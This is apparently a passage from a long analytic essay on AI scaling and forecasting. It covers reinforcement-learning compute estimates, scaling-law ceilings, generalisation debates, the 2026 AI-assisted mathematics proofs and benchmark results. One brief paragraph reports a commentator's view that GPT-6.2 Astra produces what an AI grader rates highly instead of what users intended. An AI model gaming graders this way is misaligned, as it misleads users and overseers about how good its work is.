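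Suppose a model gets through each hour of work without a fatal mistake 99 percent of the time. It will finish a 170-hour task in 18 percent of its attempts. Because the attempts are longer and most of them fail, each success takes about 900 times as much compute as on a one-hour task. If the model gets through each hour only 90 percent of the time, it succeeds once in 60 million attempts, and each success takes about 9 billion times as much compute. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it will take just under three years to grow by the first multiple and almost ten to grow by the second. The compute needed therefore depends heavily on how reliable the model already is when training on long tasks begins.

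Developers can also avoid waiting for the final result. Sutskever suggested using a value function, which estimates how well a task is going while it is still under way. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever thought developers could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so its advantage is efficiency.

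The growth of time horizons gives a rough check. If the compute required were proportional to task length and all the growth in effective compute went into longer tasks, a 10.7-fold yearly increase would double horizons every three and a half months. Since 2024 they have doubled about every 3.6 months. The match is partly luck, since compute for reinforcement learning did not grow at the same rate as the total, and models can carry over skills from short tasks to long ones. Still, if the compute required had risen exponentially with task length, steady growth in compute would have added about the same number of hours to the horizon each year instead of multiplying it. The repeated doubling is therefore evidence against the worst curves for tasks of up to about a week. It is weaker evidence about Christiano's example, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while a new employee spends the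 month learning how a particular workplace works.

### Ord's million-fold estimate

Toby Ord, who had earlier described the scaling paradox in pre-training, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales even worse. He started from two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each problem raised the score from about 20 percent to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 percent to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much training compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 was consistent with this: a 10,000-fold increase in training compute across the two models raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent.

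Ord then expressed this in terms of GPT generations. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier research suggested that a thousandfold increase in thinking time improved performance about as much as one such step. Since reinforcement learning compute had to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking time for the same gain, Ord estimated that it would have to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation.

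Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they were spending very little on it to begin with. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute. If a company spends 1 percent as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only about 9 percent to its training bill. Once it spends equal amounts on both, as a July 2025 chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the bill 5.5 times larger. Each tenfold increase after that makes the bill almost ten times larger.

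A further millionfold increase would mean replacing every chip in Grok 4's data centre with five data centres of the same size. Effective compute would grow that much in about eleven years at the slower rate and six at the faster one, according to the formula for arrival dates. Ord concluded that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning was nearly over, that future gains would come mostly from letting models think longer, and that people should expect slower progress.

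Progress did not slow in the following year. One reason is that pre-training scaling, which Ord assumed had stalled, resumed at OpenAI within months. His conversion also held methods fixed, but developers can train a model on the best of its own long answers, so the compute used to produce those answers also improves the next model. He also had to infer the slopes from charts that mostly covered a single mathematics contest and on which OpenAI had not labeled the amounts of compute. His estimate of the compute needed per gain could still be about right for the methods of 2025. His forecast failed because the other inputs changed, which is a quantitative error.

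### Fitted laws and their ceilings

Amodei told Patel in the February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential* that "we're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." He meant that scores on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Other companies have described the same pattern. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear gains on the problems used in training and smooth improvement on tasks left out of it. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps.

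Ord's charts are also log-linear, with each tenfold increase in compute adding the same number of points. He and Amodei therefore largely agree about the curve but disagree about whether anyone can afford to keep increasing compute.

Patel suggested in the same interview that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues had in fact published one four months earlier, and it was not log-linear. After more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip), they fitted an S-shaped curve:

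R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here *R*(*C*) is the share of held-out problems the model solves after training compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share it solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply it improves. If *B* is 1, a run with ten times *C*_mid gets 91 percent of the possible gain, and a run with a hundred times *C*_mid gets 99 percent, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 percentage points.

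Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But that extrapolation only doubled the compute, while the loss laws of 2020 covered eight orders of magnitude. The law also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so it can't by itself predict the effect of a larger model or a wider range of tasks.

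Ceilings matter for the reach claim because extra compute can't lift a model above its ceiling. In these experiments the ceiling depended on the training recipe and wasn't a fixed limit of reinforcement learning. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger models had higher ceilings too. Some recipes that did better at first had lower ceilings than others, so choosing by early results would have favored the wrong ones. Many adjustments that researchers had recommended changed only how quickly a model reached its ceiling.

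Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with the log-linear one in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs and extended the runs to almost twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the curves were often nearly indistinguishable. Afterwards, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both curves forecast mathematics well but were less reliable for coding and planning. The log-linear gains that a company reports may therefore be the middle part of an S-curve, and its results so far can't show how near the top is.

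*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and training settings also follow power laws in compute, and notes that few earlier studies exist. The current exponents for reinforcement learning could prove as provisional as those Kaplan and colleagues published for pre-training in 2020.

### Does the training carry over?

A scaling law for mathematics problems is weak evidence about general ability unless skill at mathematics carries over to other work. Amodei expects it to, by analogy with the early GPT models. As he recalled it, developers trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and it did not generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 generalised because they trained it on a broad selection of internet text. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same stages, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other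 tasks. He said the aim is to train on a broad enough range of tasks for the model to generalise, rather than to teach it every skill.

Sutskever sees the same practice as a sign of weakness. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but AI models are like the first, since developers collect every problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspected that developers design training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

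He divided the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, he thought, but not transform everything, so researchers were back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He said of the compute going into reinforcement learning, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." He expected the current approach to make some progress and then "peter out", because models generalise dramatically worse than people and nobody knew how to fix that.

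This objection is qualitative, but the timeline Sutskever gave with it was fairly ordinary. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045, a range that includes Erdil's median. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, and he has an interest in new ideas mattering more than enormous amounts of compute, while Amodei has the opposite interest.

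Cheng and colleagues ran a small-scale test of how skills carry over from one kind of task to another. They trained two openly available models, Qwen with 14 billion parameters and Gemma with 12 billion, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not make it better generally. These results count against the idea that narrow training reliably produces broad skill, but much less against Amodei's view, since he expects broad skill only from training on many more than two kinds of task.

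The same experiments bear on whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only brings out existing ones. After training, the models usually solved more mathematics problems on the first try, but with 1,024 tries per problem they often solved fewer than before. Qwen had become more consistent but less varied, with the average number of distinct strategies it used per question falling from 3.24 to 2.66. On a puzzle called BoxNet, however, the share of problems Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 tries rose from 34 to 51 percent. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that both results can arise from changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. If that is all reinforcement learning does, pre-training limits what the model can learn to do. But a strategy that a model would use once in a million attempts is useless in practice, so making it common gives users what amounts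 to a new ability.

Patel sided with the doubters in December 2025. Supporters of short timelines had told him that developers needed this laborious training only to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make machines learn as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he compared this to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had occupied people for most of a century, but eleven months later he was making much the same argument as those supporters.

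### Can the basic claim fail?

Critics can fairly complain that the meaning of "scaling" has moved. In 2020 it meant training larger models on more text. By 2025 it also covered reinforcement learning and longer thinking. If the word covers whatever developers try next, no result could ever count against the scaling picture. Whether the complaint succeeds depends on which claim someone is defending:

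| Version of the claim | What would refute it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger text predictors are enough | Loss keeps falling while ability stalls | Untested, because developers added other training |
| More pre-training and reinforcement learning are enough | Both keep growing while ability stalls far below human level | Not refuted |
| More compute is enough, whatever the method | Nothing | Not testable |

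The second version appears to be older than the evidence for it. Sutton's 2019 essay allowed for learning by self-play, and Amodei says, from memory, that his 2017 document covered both language models and the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Developers also treat the two kinds of training as partial substitutes. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan argued in December that if companies agreed to limit only pre-training loss, they would do more reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also listed progress outside pre-training among the weaknesses of such a limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

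The third version resembles the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, although Alexander uses it to forecast a rate of progress, a prediction that could prove wrong. He argues that new methods have mostly let scaling continue after an old one reached its limits. If language models stop improving, he expects developers to spend a few months trying ideas they already have, find one that works, and continue. He concludes that the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even if today's methods can't sustain it.

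Alexander estimates how long a new method would take to arrive with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will last more than *t* further years with probability *a* / (*a* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25 percent chance of a successor within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25 percent chance within about five years and a 50 percent chance within sixteen. He is right that someone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary can't dismiss early dates. But the same rule gives a 25 percent chance that a successor to the transformer takes more than 27 years, and that a successor to deep learning takes more than 48. If a new method is necessary, the forecast becomes much less certain in both directions.

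Amodei's hypothesis is more specific, and his seven factors make it possible to say what would count against it:

| Factor | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Raw compute | Much larger runs do no better, even with enough suitable data |
| Quantity of data | More data of the same quality stops helping long before human level |
| Quality and breadth of data | Training on more kinds of task does not help with kinds left out |
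| Length of training | Runs level off early, and neither larger models nor broader data raise the ceiling |
| An objective that can keep scaling | Models satisfy the objective ever better without becoming more capable |
| Normalisation and conditioning (the last two factors, which keep training numerically stable) | Perfectly stable runs still fail to improve |

Amodei's claim that cleverness matters little would be wrong if a new method brought enormous gains with all seven factors unchanged. The evidence so far is mixed. The precision fix that raised the ceiling in Khatri's experiments is the kind of numerical detail the last two factors describe. But changing the formula that turns rewards into adjustments to the model also raised the ceiling by a large margin, which looks more like cleverness. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data helped more than three times as much as better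 model design, which supports Amodei's claim.

The breadth of data is the factor most open to abuse, because a defender of the scaling picture can answer any failure to generalise by saying that the training was not broad enough. To rule this out, the defender has to say beforehand how much breadth should be enough. A developer could train a series of models on ten, a hundred and a thousand kinds of verifiable task, increasing the compute each time, and have experts judge their work on tasks that no program can grade, such as planning a research project. If the models kept improving at new verifiable tasks but the experts saw no improvement across the series, Sutskever's diagnosis would be right, and more reinforcement learning of the same kind would not fix the problem.

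## Whether scaling has produced general ability

Until somebody runs that experiment, the evidence has to come from existing models. Critics of scaling predicted years ago what such models would fail to do, and some of those predictions are specific enough to check.

### What Marcus, Sutton and LeCun expected

In March 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, made one of the best-known objections. He wrote that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, and that predicting words is not the "deep comprehension" that true AI would need. He also thought the laws might stop holding, since they were observations and not laws of nature.

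Comprehension is hard to test directly, but Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, made claims that outsiders can check. Developers had by then begun giving models more time to reason before answering, which he expected to work in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, but to do badly in the open-ended real world. He also wrote that companies were making only mild improvements and had not solved the core problems of unreliability, invented facts and absurd reasoning.

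Models have gained most in mathematics and coding, as Marcus predicted, but his prediction of "mild improvements" has not held up. GPT-5, released six months after the article, had a time horizon of about two hours, and fifteen months later GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Some of the optimists Marcus was attacking did no better. He quoted Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, which did not happen.

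Richard Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling often cite, but he doubts language models. He told Patel in a September 2025 interview that they learn to imitate what people write and don't learn from the results of their actions. In his view, a real learner would pick up a new job by doing it, without first needing a large share of the internet or training tasks that a developer had tailored to each skill.

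Sutton expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models eventually, but he set no date, so his prediction can't yet be proved wrong. None had done so by December 2026, though developers still build tailored training tasks, which fits his diagnosis. His objection is qualitative only if developers can't buy or simulate the experience these systems need. If they can, a learner that needs a thousand times as much experience as a person just costs more to train. But a system learning how one particular office works has only that office to learn from, and more compute won't supply the missing data.

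Yann LeCun's latest reported statement is also about data. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (30 November 2026), he said that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI. He supported this by comparing a large language model's training data with what a young child sees. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes.

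The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. One second of a child's view of a room is almost identical to the next, while text records what people have already worked out. People blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes, and they reason as well as sighted people. The conclusion also challenges only the claim that larger text predictors are enough, and the leading models now take in images as well as text and go through reinforcement learning.

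LeCun made a prediction that was easier to check on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year. Its answers count against LeCun's claim that the information was missing from text altogether, even if ChatGPT had only picked up the right words without any grasp of physics.

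LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI, to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers language models a dead end. On 29 October he and Randall Balestriero published a study in which, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, they claim that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If so, the finding is mainly about efficiency. It would count against the basic claim only if language models stayed behind however large they became.

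### What people contributed to the proofs of 2026

The most striking evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time.

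OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's staff chose to work on Millennium Prize problems after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the seven. They told some groups of AI agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth, and others to look for a counterexample. They also set easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the solution to the viscosity-free problem.

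They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, had a coding agent collect each group's most useful insights, and passed these on to the others. The winning group, which had around 10,000 agents working at once, finished about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This is closer to running a research department than to proving a theorem. The agents found the proof, but people decided which easier problem to use as a stepping stone and where to move the agents once it was solved. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with help from AI. OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's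 unpublished work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof checkers by the next day.

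Alpöge seems to have contributed much more mathematics than OpenAI's staff. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stressed that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months. Alpöge himself said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude also drew on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people had written in Lean over several years.

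Forecasters did not expect this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. People with strong forecasting records gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the prize problems by the end of 2026. These were errors about timing, and in both cases people expected progress to be slower than it was.

Marcus called the proof amazing but compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 by brute force and did not lead to much else. He described the proof as 250,000 pages long and hardly elegant. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages. A 76,000-line version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer, appeared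 within five days of the release. The original length is therefore weak evidence of how much of the work was brute force.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it leaves open whether the ability that produced the proofs is general.

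### The same models on other work

Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-6 Astra, which wrote OpenAI's fluid proof in Lean, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about photographs. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This suggests that language models have some ability to deal with the physical world, though their control of the robot is far from dependable. The less a model was trained on robot control, the stronger the evidence such a result gives of general ability.

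Models look less capable when tested on office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. If he is right, training on graded tasks can improve a model's scores while it still fails to do part of the job.

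### Easy questions and repeated tries

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers sampled six answers to every question. Their consistency score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

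The five most consistent models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent for consistency. Much of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time if its errors fell at random. The five models did better than that because some of their errors fell on the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

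People were not perfectly reliable either. The volunteers answered each original question once, without tools, and got 90.8 percent right. If their mistakes fell at random, a person with that accuracy would get four questions in a row right 68 percent of the time. The question selection also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong and only originals that at least three of four people had solved. The test therefore doesn't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

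Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. On the original questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation, while the models did the reverse. More reasoning also helped the models much less on visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its consistency rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision. *HumanSightBench (2026)*, which tested models on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

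Some mistakes fit Marcus's objection closely. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model treated a false premise as true or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given. A system that predicts likely text would make such mistakes, but people make them too. Three of the four volunteers named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

The visual weakness is shrinking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31 percent for consistency on vision questions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62 percent. OpenAI's score rose from 74 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 90 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Both companies are still building general-purpose language models, so vision looks more like an ability these models acquire late than one they can't acquire.

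### Judging research proposals

Vision questions have definite answers, so developers can train on them directly. Judgments about which research idea is better are harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on such judgments using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers read the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test includes only pairs on which they reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for an experienced researcher.

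Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test's 92 pairs are too few to show that models are getting worse at judging research. A model that guessed would score between 40 and 60 percent in about 19 out of 20 such tests, so even the best result in August was at the edge of that range. Still, the two rounds suggest that no model tested is close to the researchers' level.

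The test has other weaknesses. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used very little reasoning and had no web search. The scoring also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model that predicted which projects would succeed better than they did could lose points for disagreeing with them. Carrying out the proposals and scoring the models against the results would avoid this problem, but would cost much more.

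METR's November results on open-ended tasks also suggest weak judgement, which strengthens the evidence from the *TASTE* scores.

### Proof and the work above proof

The doubt that remains after those results is narrower than the one Marcus raised in 2022. Scaling may produce extraordinary ability on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but little of that ability may carry over to other work. Amodei gives about a 5 percent chance that AI will still be unable to do some hard-to-verify tasks in ten years. That outcome would be much more likely if Sutskever is right that models generalise far worse than people.

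Toby Ord gave the clearest statement of the doubt as it applies to mathematics, where the models are strongest. He wrote *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* on 23 August 2026, before either prize problem was solved. He pointed out that machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of the manipulation of formulas after that. They are now taking over proof. He ranked two kinds of work above proof: asking the right questions and opening new fields.

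His argument about questions starts from the fact that more mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach an interesting one before the stars burned out if it went through them one by one. The ability to judge whether a question is interesting would not solve this, because there would still be too many candidates to consider. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while looking at hardly any of the bad ones.

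Ord also measured how much of the work a question contains. A yes-or-no question and its answer together make a complete proposition. The answer supplies at most one bit, so the question already contains the rest. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the corresponding question contains at least 199. This is a neat way to show that a good question is worth a lot, but bits don't measure difficulty, as the Riemann hypothesis shows, since one person posed it and settling it took 167 years.

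He also argued, more practically, that developers cannot reliably reward a system in training for asking good questions, because nobody has a good test of whether it does. He saw little reason to expect AI to learn this skill unless it emerges as a by-product of pre-training or of learning to prove things. He did not claim that AI would never acquire it, and he thought it might do so very quickly.

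Patel quoted Ord but argued that a great deal is possible without the ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields, since AI had solved a famous problem without it. He thought this mattered most for AI research, which needs less theory. He cited Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1 percent in February.

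In reply, Patel concedes most of what Ord said. This shows only that AI research might manage without much skill at choosing questions, not that skill at proof carries over to it. Even that depends on experiments using little compute. If a laboratory could try every idea, judgement would hardly matter, but a large training run can use as much compute as hundreds of smaller experiments. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether models can recognise an unsound proposal before anyone runs it. They warn that research agents without this ability may spread flawed methods faster than they advance science.

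Ord's standard is also very high, since hardly any mathematician has opened a new field. He says someone could have explained the geometry of curved or higher-dimensional spaces to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of either for two thousand years. A system that never opened a field could still do the work of most professional mathematicians. Asking good questions within an existing field is the fairer test, because ordinary researchers do it regularly.

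The Riemann proof may supply some evidence. In March Tao said that people prize the problem partly because a proof should need a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant areas. If he was right, the proof contains one of these. Williams wrote that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. If mathematicians find a new idea in it, they will also have to work out whether it came from Alpöge or from Claude.

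### How much carries over

Marcus and Yudkowsky nearly agree on where the boundary lies. Marcus wrote that the method has limited reach because answers are easy to check formally in mathematics but hard to check elsewhere. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. They disagree about how much valuable work people can test.

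A simple model shows when weak carry-over would be a delay and when it would be a permanent limit. Let *c* be the number of times the time horizon on hard-to-verify work doubles for each doubling on verifiable tasks. Then:

months to close today's gap = log₂(size of gap) × doubling time on verifiable tasks / c

Here, closing the gap means reaching the level that verifiable tasks have reached now. For illustration, take Naam's 133-fold gap between benchmark tasks and OpenAI's internal research work, and a doubling time of 3.6 months:

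| Carry-over (c) | Time to reach today's verifiable level | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 years | 133× |
| 0.5 | 4.2 years | 1,300× |
| 0.2 | 10.6 years | 5,400× |
| 0.1 | 21 years | 8,500× |
| 0 | Never | 13,500× |

If the carry-over *c* is zero, a forecast based on verifiable tasks is wrong in its basic claim about other tasks, whereas if *c* is 0.5 or 0.2, only the date is wrong. Very small values should be treated as zero because at 0.01 the wait would be more than two centuries, and compute can't keep growing at its present rate for nearly that long.

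The last column of the table warns against a tempting inference. Whenever *c* is below 1, the gap widens even while the weaker ability improves. A widening gap between mathematics and office work is therefore no proof that office work has stopped improving. The thing to watch is the weaker ability itself, over several generations of models:

| Evidence | If carry-over is slow | If it has stopped |
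|---|---|---|
| Expert-judged work by successive models | Keeps improving, even if mathematics improves faster | Stays flat while verifiable scores rise |
| Larger models with the same mix of training | Do better on judged work | Do no better |
| Training directly on some kinds of judged work | Also helps with other kinds | Helps only with the kinds in training |

Evidence of a permanent limit would have to include all three results in the last column, and those results would have to persist after developers had seriously tried to overcome them. Otherwise the cause might be neglect. Vision scores rose from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, so a forecaster who had called that weakness permanent based on Fable 5.1 would have been wrong.

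The test must also be large enough to detect progress. If two models' mistakes are unrelated, it takes roughly 350 pairs of proposals to show reliably that a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 percent isn't luck, and *TASTE* has 92. Ho and colleagues collected 1,099 proposals, with expert judgements on 327 of them, which is closer to the size needed to track research judgement across model generations.

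## Testing an estimate of how far off a forecast is

Tracking research judgement takes a few hundred comparisons, but a forecast of when human-level AI will first arrive can be checked against only one outcome. Even that outcome may be only weak evidence of which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of arrival by 2030, another gives 20 percent, and a reader trusts both equally. If it arrives by then, the reader would favour the first forecaster at 71 percent, because the first gave that outcome 2.5 times as much probability as the second. If it doesn't, the reader would favour the second at 62 percent, because the second gave that outcome 80 percent and the first gave it 50, a ratio of only 1.6.

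Real forecasts can be even harder to tell apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a question from its 2022 tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on general questions). The question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this 9 percent and the superforecasters 1 percent. If Bostrom affirms it, the odds in favour of the experts' forecast rise ninefold, but if he doesn't, they barely change, by a factor of 0.92.

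Asking one philosopher for a ruling is one way to handle a vague target, but much narrower targets can be vague too. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later decided that the prediction was clearly wrong, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

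The tests used to measure progress also change before a forecast's date arrives. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release, and METR has warned that its own longest time-horizon estimates are unreliable. Anyone checking a forecast for 2035 will probably have to link results from several generations of tests.

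### Seven systems with both measurements

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public records on 62 AI systems, using evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones from these records but found them too thin for that analysis. Some of the systems are closed models, which only their developers can run directly, and the rest are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

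| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Systems selected | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

A forecaster who wants to estimate how horizon length depends on compute can therefore use only seven systems. These include no closed models from 2026, because none of those has a compute estimate. Anthropic's December disclosure helps only a little, since it gives an upper limit for most of the year's Claude models rather than a figure for each. Costa also warns against treating the figures as missing at random, because companies decide what to disclose.

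Of the audit's 71 substantive results, 52 (73 percent) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates an effective number of sources by squaring each source's share of the results, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. This gives 1.85, although 16 sources appear in the audit. If METR's figures for how long tasks take people were all too high, for example, the error would affect all 52 results, so they aren't 52 independent checks.

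Changes to the test cause a further problem. Seven systems have horizons on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test, and Costa fitted a line to their logarithms:

log₂(new horizon) = constant + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

With a slope of 1.206, each doubling on the old version counts as about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of 5.5 months becomes 4.6 months. A slope of 1 would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. With the shorter doubling time, the simple formula for going from a one-hour horizon to a 6,000-hour one gives a wait of 57 months instead of 69, though no model has improved. A forecaster could avoid this by converting the required horizon to the new scale as well, but that would mean extending a line fitted to existing models to tasks that take people years.

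The size of this effect is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which gives waits of 68 to 50 months. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent change in slope would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, even though they have wide margins of error.

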